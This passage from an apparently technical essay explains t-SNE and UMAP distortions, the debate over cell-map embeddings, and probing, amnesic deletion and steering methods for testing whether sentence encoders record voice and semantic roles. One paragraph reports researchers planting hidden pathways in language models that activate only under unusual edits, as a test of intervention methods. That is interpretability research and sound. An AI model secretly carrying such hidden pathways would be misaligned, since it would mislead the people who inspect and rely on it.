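This curve has a heavy tail, meaning it falls slowly at large distances. Van der Maaten and Hinton chose it because a plane has too little room. Eleven points can be equidistant in ten dimensions, but only three can in a plane. In the method's predecessor, similarity on the map fell as $\exp(-d^2)$, so a pair with a hundredth of the maximum similarity would ideally be 2.1 units apart. With the heavy tail, the same pair would ideally be 9.9 units apart. Moderately distant points can therefore spread out, which opens gaps between groups.

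Finally, the program moves the points to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the mismatch between the two sets of probabilities:

$$C = \sum_{i \neq j} p_{ij} \log \frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}, \qquad \frac{\partial C}{\partial y_i} = 4 \sum_j \frac{(p_{ij} - q_{ij})(y_i - y_j)}{1 + \lVert y_i - y_j \rVert^2}$$

The second formula gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and each point moves the opposite way. Two points attract each other if $p_{ij}$ is larger than $q_{ij}$ and repel each other if it is smaller. Separating true neighbours raises the loss much more than putting unrelated points together.

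In the 2008 experiments, the points started at random positions near the centre. A different random start can produce a different map. For the first 50 of 1,000 rounds, van der Maaten and Hinton multiplied every $p_{ij}$ by 4, which pulls neighbours into tight clumps that can move past one another.

### How UMAP differs

McInnes, Healy and Melville describe the other method in *UMAP* (2018). It links each point to its $k$ nearest neighbours and gives each link a weight:

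$$w_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\max(0,\, d_{ij} - \rho_i)}{\sigma_i}\right)$$

Here $d_{ij}$ is the distance between points $i$ and $j$, $\rho_i$ is the distance from point $i$ to its nearest neighbour, and $\sigma_i$ makes the weights add up to $\log_2 k$. The nearest neighbour always gets a weight of 1, however far away it is. If the two directions give weights $a$ and $b$, the link gets a weight of $a + b - ab$.

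The layout step pulls linked points together and pushes each point away from a random sample of the others. It usually starts from positions computed from the graph, but the random sampling still makes the results differ from run to run. The min-dist setting, which McInnes and colleagues call essentially aesthetic, controls how tightly points can pack together.

### What the maps keep and lose

Both methods mainly preserve local neighbourhoods. They adapt the width of the neighbourhood to each point's surroundings, so a tight group and a loose one can come out the same size. Distances between clusters are also unreliable. Coda, Arias-Castro and Mishne (2025) explain in *Cluster and then Embed* that when t-SNE starts from random positions, the relative positions of the clusters that form in its early stage are meaningless. Starting from a PCA plot may help. In one of their examples, ten clusters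 were all equally far apart, but t-SNE arranged some of them in a ring around the others. So the 2014 phrase map could show that phrases about lengths of time were neighbours, but not how far they were from the names of countries.

McInnes and colleagues list similar weaknesses themselves. Unlike principal components, the dimensions of a UMAP map have no specific meaning. The method can also find structure in noise, much as people see constellations among the stars. They advise care with fewer than 500 points, and Denning and colleagues' 94 sentences with four variants each would make 470, counting the originals.

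New sentences are also hard to add to these maps reliably. Liu, Ma and Zhong (2024), in *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, point out that t-SNE's positions depend on all the points together, so adding one means running the program again. UMAP software can place new points on an existing map, but this can create false structure. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) fitted UMAP to cell data and then used it to place points drawn uniformly at random, which took on a structure like that of the cells. New passives that land among the old ones on a UMAP map are therefore weaker evidence than new passives that land on the same side of a fixed PCA axis as the old ones.

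### Clusters that look stronger than they are

Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) proved in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that you can't infer from a t-SNE map how strong the clusters in the data are. They measured strength with the silhouette score. A point's score is $(b - a)/\max(a, b)$, where $a$ is its average distance to the rest of its own cluster and $b$ is its average distance to the nearest other cluster. The average over all points is 1 for perfectly separated clusters and around 0 for barely separated ones.

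For any dataset divided into two or more clusters of at least two points each, and any fraction between 0 and 1, there is another dataset of the same size with the same possible t-SNE maps at every perplexity. The new dataset's silhouette score is that fraction of the original's. The proof adds a constant $C$ to all the squared distances. This multiplies every term in the numerator and denominator of $p_{j|i}$ by $\exp(-C/2\sigma_i^2)$, so the factor cancels.

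For example, suppose paraphrases are 1 unit apart and all other sentences are 2 units apart. Adding 100 to the squared distances changes 1 and 2 to 10.05 and 10.20. The paraphrases are now barely closer together than the other sentences, but the map is the same. Something similar happens if each sentence vector contains a large component at right angles to the other vectors' components. Ignoring that component can be useful, and Bergam and colleagues mention earlier work suggesting that it filters out noise, but a reader can't tell from the map how much was ignored.

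A second theorem shows that any two maps t-SNE can produce from the same number of points, however different they look, can come from datasets whose squared distances differ by an arbitrarily small percentage. When Bergam and colleagues tested this with 200 nearly equidistant points, changes of about 1% produced strikingly different maps. A third theorem limits how far an outlier can be from all the other points on the map. For large datasets, that gap can't exceed about 3.27 times the width of the rest (or 3.27 units, if the rest are less than 1 unit wide), even if the outlier is thousands of times further away in the data.

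These theorems cover every map where the gradient is zero, including some that the program might never reach. They also allow the data to have up to $n-1$ dimensions. The weakly clustered dataset in the first theorem keeps the order of the distances, so its map still shows the right neighbours. Reducing the vectors with PCA first breaks the exact equality, but in a test with two clusters, datasets with very different silhouette scores still produced similar maps.

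One of their experiments used sentence-encoder vectors for 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics. Adding 220 artificial points, each made by averaging a cluster centre with random articles, roughly halved the silhouette score of the original articles on the map, while adding 1,100 distant outliers caused no comparable drop. The averaged points disrupt the map because the centre of a high-dimensional cluster is closer to its members than they are to one another, by a factor of about $\sqrt{2}$ if the cluster is an unstructured cloud. A point near the centre can therefore become the nearest neighbour of many articles and take up much of their neighbour probability.

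### The dispute over maps of cells

Biologists often use these maps to sort cells by gene activity, and Chari and Pachter measured the distortion in several such datasets. They compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the full data with its 30 nearest on the map, using a measure that is 0 when the two sets are identical and 1 when they share no cells. The averages were consistently above 0.7, which corresponds to fewer than 14 shared neighbours out of 30. They also ranked cell types by their distance from one another, and the rankings on the map and in the full data had a correlation of 0.4 or less. In small groups of cells that were equidistant in the data, the ratio of the largest distance to the smallest rose between 4-fold and 200-fold on the map.

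They also trained a network to arrange cells in the shape of an elephant. On two measures of how well a map preserves the distances between cell types and the spread within them, the elephant did about as well as t-SNE and UMAP. They concluded that such maps are counterproductive for exploring data.

Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced the elephant result but objected that both measures assess only how well distances are preserved. They looked instead at each cell's ten nearest neighbours on the map. Predicting a cell's type from these neighbours was more than 90% accurate with t-SNE and UMAP, but less than 62% accurate with the elephant or a two-component PCA plot. The cell types came from earlier clustering, which might have favoured t-SNE and UMAP, but simulated cells with known types led to the same conclusion. Chari and Pachter,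 however, using 50 neighbours and partly different data, found that types were harder to predict from the map than from the full data, while Lause and colleagues found them about as easy or easier to predict.

Both groups accept that the maps distort distances. Lause and colleagues recommend using the maps only to form hypotheses, which researchers should then test on the original data. A review by 21 specialists, *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025), takes a similar position and mentions maps that revealed duplicated samples, wrong labels and clusters of retracted papers.

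This defence works better for topics than for voice. Lause and colleagues also counted how many of a cell's ten nearest neighbours on the map were among its ten nearest in the data, and the share was below 40% for every method. The neighbours on the map were mostly cells of the right type, but usually not the cells that were nearest in the data. A map can show whether "the lawyer saved the author" is closer to its passive or to its role reversal only if it gets the individual neighbours right.

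### Measuring the distortion

Many scores measure the quality of a map. Stress compares distances on the map with those in the data. Trustworthiness measures whether neighbours on the map are neighbours in the data, and continuity measures the reverse. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich, 2025) argues that such scores are hard to interpret for a single map, and that they can't show whether a missing cluster is absent from the data or was lost in the layout.

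They propose examining the links between neighbours before drawing the map. For each point, precision is the share of its total link weight that goes to points with the same label, and recall is based on how many of the points with that label it is linked to. When half the sentences are labelled active and half passive, an average precision of about 50% means that the links are not concentrated within either voice. Any separation by voice on the map must then come from the layout.

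Liu and colleagues look for discontinuities in the map by changing one input vector slightly, holding all the other points still, and measuring how far that vector's best position on the map jumps. Large jumps reveal two kinds of false structure: overlapping groups that the map separates, and small islands that appear at arbitrary places when the perplexity is low. To avoid the islands, they recommend plotting a score for this second type of discontinuity against perplexity, and choosing a perplexity no lower than the point where the curve levels off.

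### Maps of active and passive sentences

Suppose we map 200 active sentences about unrelated events together with their passives. Each passive shares nearly all its words with its active version, so the two are probably nearest neighbours. To keep the calculation simple, let every active–passive pair be $d$ apart and all other sentences $D$ apart, with $d$ smaller than $D$. t-SNE adjusts the width until the perplexity is right, and this alone determines the probabilities:

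| Perplexity | Probability of the sentence's own active or passive version | Probability of each of the 398 others |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 81% | 0.05% |
| 30 | 55% | 0.11% |
| 50 | 46% | 0.14% |

These figures are the same whether $d$ is 1% of $D$ or 99% of it. The map will show 200 islands of two sentences each even if making a sentence passive moves its vector almost as far as replacing it with an unrelated one, so the islands are not good evidence that the encoder ignores voice. UMAP has the same problem because it always gives the nearest neighbour a weight of 1.

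Adding the role reversals can produce the opposite mistake. Each event now has four sentences, two active and two passive. Suppose each sentence is slightly closer to its role reversal, which has the same voice, than to the other two. At a perplexity of 2, the reversal gets 77% of the probability and the other two get about 11% each, however small the difference in distance. The map may then split every island by voice. At a perplexity of 5 or more, three close neighbours can't produce the required perplexity, so the width must grow until it includes other events, and a tiny difference within the island no longer matters.

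A map can also miss voice completely. In the earlier rough model, a shift of 2.5 was enough for a probe to detect voice accurately. That shift adds 6.25 to the squared distance between an active and a passive sentence, but squared distances between unrelated sentences average 2,000 and vary by about 89. Sentences with the same voice would hardly be more likely to be neighbours, so the map wouldn't group them at any perplexity. The PCA step that usually comes before t-SNE may also remove such a small difference. Van der Maaten and Hinton first reduced their data to 30 principal components, and biologists often use 50.

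Changing the settings is therefore a useful check before trusting a map of sentence vectors. The perplexity, or UMAP's number of neighbours, should range from about 5 to well above the number of variants per event. The random start, the number of principal components kept beforehand and whether the numbers are standardised should vary too. Groups that come and go with these settings are probably artefacts. The 200 islands would remain under most of these changes, though, because the sentences in them really are nearest neighbours, although the map misrepresents how close they are.

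The fix that Coda and colleagues propose could show this. Their method divides the data into clusters, maps each cluster separately, and then arranges the maps by sliding, turning or flipping them, which doesn't change their shape. The user can spread them out so they don't overlap. If each cluster consisted of an active sentence, its passive and its role reversal, PCA could draw the three points without distortion. The full map would then contain a few hundred triangles with accurate sides, and a reader could see in each one whether the passive or the reversal was closer to the original.

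## How to check what a picture or a probe suggests

If the passive were closer to the original sentence than the role reversal in most of those triangles, we would know how the distances compare for those sentences, but not what causes them or whether a decoder uses them. Probes and interventions can address both questions, but they need controls because they can also succeed for the wrong reason.

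### What a probe can learn by itself

A probe learns from labelled examples, so part of its accuracy may come from memorising them. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much. Their main task was part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe reads a word's vector and assigns the word one of 45 labels, such as "singular noun". For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, which the word kept wherever it occurred. Grammar is no help with such labels, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its label. They defined selectivity as a difference between two accuracies:

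$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

The vectors came from ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018:

| Probe | Vectors | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | ELMo, layer 1 | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
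| Linear | ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Linear | Untrained network | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

The large hidden layer gained only 0.1 points on the real task and memorised nearly all the random labels, so we can learn little about the vectors from its success. Judged by accuracy, layer 2 also looks slightly worse than layer 1 and barely better than an untrained network. But selectivity suggests that probes on vectors from layer 1 and the untrained network may get more help from recognising individual words.

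Selectivity has problems too. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best model for a control task is one that purely memorises, and that a word like "love", which can be a noun or a verb, has only one control label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.5% on the control task, only 19.8 points below its score on the real task. Selectivity would have ranked it as the worst probe, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The random control labels depend on the word's identity, which the vectors record, so control accuracy reflects the vectors as well as the probe.

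For sentences about lawyers and authors, testing on new nouns and verbs is a simpler safeguard, because memorised words no longer help. It doesn't protect against a cue that the new sentences share with the old ones. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) controls for such a cue. Its probes predict whether a state from a model's written reasoning will work when transplanted into another run. States from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position. One control shuffled the labels among states at the same position. The real probes still beat this control by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in another, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

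The same approach works for probes that identify the agent. If 83% of the sentences in a sample are active, a probe that detects only which noun comes first will name the agent correctly 83% of the time. Shuffling the agent labels among sentences with the same first noun leaves that score at 83%, which shows that the probe relies only on the first noun.

A linear probe may use a correlated cue even when the property itself is easy to read, as Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*. Their result covers probes that choose the boundary with the widest gap to the nearest training examples. Logistic regression approaches the same boundary if the classes are separable and training continues long enough. Suppose one coordinate is +1 for passives and −1 for actives, and another is +1 for long sentences and −1 for short ones. If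 all the training passives are long and all the actives short, the vectors are (1, 1) and (−1, −1). A probe that uses only voice is always right, with a gap of 1 on either side of the boundary. Weighting voice and length equally widens the gap to 1.41, so the trained probe uses both, although length adds no accuracy.

### Predicting the vector from the properties

A regression in the opposite direction can separate correlated properties, provided that the sample contains enough exceptions to the correlation. Shen and colleagues call this an encoding probe, and it is how they compared speaker identity with speech sounds. Its error measure is the share of the variance in the vectors $v$ that the predictions $\hat v$ fail to explain:

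$$UV = \frac{\sum \lVert v - \hat v \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert v - \bar v \rVert^2}$$

The rise in $UV$ when they leave out one group of properties is what that group contributes beyond all the others.

For BERT, Shen and colleagues used about 180,000 tokens. One group of properties consisted of word vectors that don't depend on context. The other was syntactic: part of speech, grammatical relation, depth in the sentence's tree, position and sentence length. Dropping either group raised $UV$, though dropping the word vectors raised it more. BERT's vectors therefore reflect something about syntax that the words alone don't supply. Some of it might just be the word's position, since the syntactic group included position.

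The method also shows when a decodable property isn't prominent. In a speech model trained further to identify speakers, probes could still recover speech sounds from the top layers, but the sounds explained a negligible share of the variance.

Shen and colleagues advise caution in ranking the groups, because a group's contribution depends on how many numbers describe it and how much information those numbers carry. Their regression is linear, so it can miss nonlinear effects. It is also observational, so it can't show whether the model uses a property.

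### Removing a property

If a model uses a property, removing it from the vectors should make the model worse at its task. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this on BERT's last layer. They trained a linear probe for a property, removed the probe's directions from every vector, and trained a new probe on what remained. They repeated this until no linear probe did better than always choosing the most common label, then measured how well BERT still predicted words.

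Deleting directions does damage whatever they contain, so the researchers also deleted the same number of random directions. Before any deletion, BERT predicted 94% of the words correctly. The score was this high because the words were visible in the input.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | Word prediction after deletion | After deleting random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
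| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

A probe identified where phrases start with accuracy far above the 59% expected from guessing, yet removing this information did not hurt BERT's performance. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have used the information in an earlier layer. Across the six properties they tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of removing the property.

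The result for grammatical relations is much weaker than it looks, because deleting 738 directions leaves only 30 of the 768. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the experiments and found that, for two of the properties, deleting random directions did more damage than the targeted deletion. They then tried mean projection, which deletes only one direction per class, the difference between that class's average vector and the average of the rest. With 41 directions deleted for grammatical relations, word prediction accuracy fell to 79.5%, against 94.0% with 41 random ones. BERT's last layer seems to use grammatical relations, but the loss is about 15 points rather than 87.

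As a further check, both studies attached the correct labels to the damaged vectors and retrained the output layer. In the 2025 experiments, this brought word prediction after mean projection back to about 97%, as expected if the labels were the missing information.

Mean projection is simple for voice. With $d$ as the direction from the average active vector to the average passive one, scaled to length 1, and $\mu$ as the overall average, each vector $h$ becomes

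$$h' = h - \big((h - \mu) \cdot d\big)\, d$$

*Steering the Language Axis* (2026) uses the same formula to delete the direction that separates one language from another. Deleting the direction that separates active from passive sentences makes their averages coincide, so logistic regression can no longer tell them apart, though a nonlinear probe might.

None of this solves the problem of correlated cues that Kumar and colleagues identified. In the example with voice and length, both the probe and the difference of averages point along (1, 1). Deleting that direction moves every long passive and every short active to (0, 0), which destroys length along with voice. A model that used only length would then get worse and would seem to have needed voice. Short passives at (1, −1) and long actives at (−1, 1) don't move, so their voice can still be read from their vectors. The training sentences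 have to include enough short passives and long actives, because more careful deletion can't fix this.

### Changing a property

Researchers can also change a property's value instead of deleting it, then check whether the output changes accordingly. *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (Zhou, McCoy and Frank, 2026) does this with a preference that matters for sentences like those about the card. English allows both "I gave her a book" and "I gave a book to her", and verbs differ in how strongly they favour one form over the other.

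They gave Llama-2-13B a series of sentences with the same verb and the same form, and saved its state at the last verb. When they added averages of such states to the model's state at the verb of a new sentence, the model shifted towards that form, from about layer 15 of 40 onwards. They then reduced 2,200 of these vectors to 50 principal components, rescaled the components to equal variance, and fitted a regression that predicts a verb's preference from them. If $\beta$ is the list of regression weights, the smallest change that moves the prediction from $\hat y$ to $y^*$ is

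$$\Delta z = \frac{y^* - \hat y}{\lVert \beta \rVert^2}\, \beta$$

In the unedited vectors, verbs that prefer "to" pushed the model towards "to" more than other verbs did. After Zhou and colleagues edited the vectors to reverse each verb's preference, those verbs pushed it towards "to" the least. Giving all the verbs the same preference removed the differences. Editing only the most influential component worked about as well as editing all 50. PCA contributed to a causal claim here, but the edits provided the evidence.

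Another result of the experiment is a reason to be careful about saying that a model "uses" information. People and language models adapt more strongly to a verb when it appears in a form it rarely takes. The vectors contained the information needed for this effect, and editing that information changed the output as predicted, but adding the unedited vectors didn't produce the effect. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the model can respond to this information without using it when the vectors are simply added.

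An edit can produce the right answer through a part of the network that normally does nothing. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every ordinary test prompt and became active only when an edit pushed the network into an unusual state. Three types of pathway drove individual units outside their normal range. Liu and Chen tested these with a kind of intervention that searches for the direction that changes the answer most reliably. On a task about "he" and "she", 81% to 100% of its successes depended mainly on the planted pathways. Measuring the distance between the edited state and natural ones didn't reveal these cases.

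Liu and Chen instead hold the later units within the range they have in ordinary runs with the same output, and check whether the answer stays the same. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, almost all successful edits passed this check. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of the successful edits for subject–verb agreement failed it when the search had to avoid the main directions. The check is less reliable for pathways that keep every unit within its normal range.

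Large edits also have more obvious side effects. In *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) found that poorly chosen settings for their edits could change the topic or make the text degenerate. Their edits changed the tense of 94% to 96% of freely generated sentences without producing broken text. For aspect, such as "is driving" instead of "drives", the best settings succeeded in 51% and 66% of cases, and in only 18% when the model had to copy or transform a given sentence. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) describes a more limited edit for singular and plural verbs, which acts only where the model is likely to choose a word such as "is" or "are", and only as strongly as necessary.

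It is harder to show convincingly that an edit has changed who did what to whom. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, gave models prompts such as "the actor will see the student. the student will be seen by the". Replacing part of the model's state with the state from a prompt about a linguist made the model answer "linguist". The replacement worked at the subject in early layers and at the last token in late layers. This shows how the word reaches the answer, but the model doesn't need roles to produce it, because the unfinished sentence already mentions the student and the model only has to supply the other person.

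In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) ruled out that shortcut by varying a person's role independently of their position in the sentence, across four constructions including passives and clefts ("it was the author that..."). They tested Qwen3.6-27B and two Gemma 3 models. Linear probes could read the roles almost perfectly from the full state, even for pairs of people that weren't in the training data. Dawlah and colleagues then pushed the state towards "agent" or "patient" and asked the model who had acted.

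A push along a direction can make the model name the doctor more often without changing how it represents who did what. Dawlah and colleagues therefore compared sentences in which the doctor was the agent with sentences in which the doctor was the patient, and measured whether the push changed the gap between them. It changed the gap no more than equally strong pushes along control directions did. The controls were a random direction, one fitted with shuffled labels, and one for a person the sentence didn't mention. The direction evidently affected answers about roles, but the model doesn't use it to assign them. Dawlah and colleagues also decided in advance how far a push had to move the answers before they would interpret a lack of effect, since a push that is too weak would have no effect even if the model did use the direction.

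### A procedure for order and voice

Checking the 2014 claim requires several of these tests together. A suitable collection would have 400 sets of four sentences, each with an active sentence, its passive, and the same two sentences with the people swapped. As in the materials of Denning and colleagues, either person should be able to do the action. Each verb should have the same form for the past tense and the participle, as "save" does. Every set should also have a version that ends in "last week". "The lawyer saved the author last week" has seven words, as many as "the author was saved by the lawyer", so length no longer reveals voice. Researchers should choose the layer, the pooling rule and any rescaling before looking at the results. They should use 300 sets for fitting and the other 100, with different nouns and verbs, for testing.

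**Distances.** Call the vectors of a set $A_1$ (the lawyer saves, active), $P_1$ (the same event, passive), $A_2$ and $P_2$ (the author saves). Three combinations isolate the effects of voice, first noun and roles:

$$V = \tfrac14(A_1 + A_2 - P_1 - P_2), \quad O = \tfrac14(A_1 + P_2 - A_2 - P_1), \quad R = \tfrac14(A_1 + P_1 - A_2 - P_2)$$

If $m$ is the average of the four, then $A_1 = m + V + O + R$, and the others differ only in their signs. Changing the voice while keeping the roles moves $A_1$ by $-2(V + O)$, but it moves $A_2$ by $-2(V - O)$. Averaging the squared distances over both pairs cancels the cross terms:

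$$D_{\text{voice}} = 4\big(\lVert V \rVert^2 + \lVert O \rVert^2\big), \qquad D_{\text{reversal}} = 4\big(\lVert O \rVert^2 + \lVert R \rVert^2\big)$$

Word order contributes equally to both. Paraphrases are therefore closer than reversals, on average, exactly when roles move the vector more than voice does. Three encoders with invented values show how this works:

| Imaginary encoder | $\lVert V \rVert^2$ | $\lVert O \rVert^2$ | $\lVert R \rVert^2$ | $D_{\text{voice}}$ | $D_{\text{reversal}}$ |
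|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Records voice and the first noun | 1 | 3 | 0 | 16 | 12 |
| Also records roles | 1 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 20 |

For a true bag of words, $O$ and $R$ are exactly zero, so shared words can't explain a large $R$. To rule out chance, one can compute the difference $D_{\text{reversal}} - D_{\text{voice}}$ for each set, flip its sign in a random half or so of the sets, average the results, and repeat this thousands of times. The original average should lie well outside the range of the sign-flipped averages.

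But a nonzero $R$ doesn't prove that the encoder records roles. The second noun is the fifth word in the active sentence and the seventh in the passive, so an encoder that records only word positions would also make $R$ nonzero. Clefts put the nouns in other positions, so they are a good test of whether anything learned from the four basic sentences is about roles rather than positions.

Subtracting each set's average removes the topic, which would otherwise dominate the PCA picture. PCA on the 300 fitting sets then gives the axes, and the other 100 sets are plotted on them too. The explained variance to report is the share of the new sets' variance that falls on those axes. If the groups also appear in the new sets, they weren't an accident of a few sentences.

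Even then, the picture can give the wrong ranking of the properties. Making a sentence passive may move the vectors of all sets in a similar direction, but the direction of a role reversal probably depends on the two nouns, as in the formula McCoy and colleagues found. Suppose the third imaginary encoder has all of $V$ in one direction and the rest spread evenly over a hundred others. The first component is then voice, with 17% of the variance, and no other direction has even 1%. Roles would be invisible in the picture although they account for 67% of the variance within sets, while the distances would show that reversing roles moves the vector more than changing the voice does.

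Shuffled labels are useful here too. If someone searched through many components before choosing the two that separate the voices best, they have to repeat the search for every shuffle.

A probe for voice should be tested on pairs like the earlier one about a lawyer who called and was saved, so that it can't identify the voice just from the words "was" and "by".

To test whether a noun is the agent, a probe needs that noun as an input. A bilinear probe computes $n^\top M s + b^\top n$ from the noun's vector $n$ and the sentence vector $s$, where $M$ and $b$ are learned. For any one noun this is linear in $s$, so the probe can't get all four sentences right if the sentence vector records only voice and the first noun, as two separate shifts. A probe with a hidden layer could, by combining voice and order itself. To measure this effect, one can train the same probe on a bag-of-words vector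 with the first noun's vector attached. Any success there comes from the probe's own computation. Testing on new nouns and verbs rules out memorisation, and testing on clefts makes it harder for the probe to rely on counted positions.

With a translation network, one can intervene by adding the average of $-2V$ over the fitting sets to the vector of a new active sentence. This can turn it into something like a passive sentence's vector, which the decoder then translates into French. Suppose 60 of 100 translations became passive, but only three did so with random vectors of the same length (these figures are invented). The decoder would then be responding to something specific in the direction of the average. The translations should still name the right rescuer, and the changed vectors should stay within the normal range.

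Changing only the roles, by adding $-2R$ to $A_1$, is more awkward because the result would combine the active voice and the lawyer in first place with the author as agent, and none of the four sentences has that combination. The cleft "it was the lawyer that the author saved" does, so its translation shows what the decoder should produce. The direction $R$ has to come from sets of sentences with the same two people and other verbs, since it may not carry over to new nouns.

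If a strong enough edit to the sentence vector doesn't change the 2014 network's output, that is evidence that the network doesn't use the edited information, because its decoder had only that vector to work from. In a GPT-style model, later tokens can still draw on the earlier ones, so editing the last token's vector might have no effect even if the model uses roles constantly. For a search system that ranks passages by cosine similarity, checking the distances is enough, and no intervention is needed.
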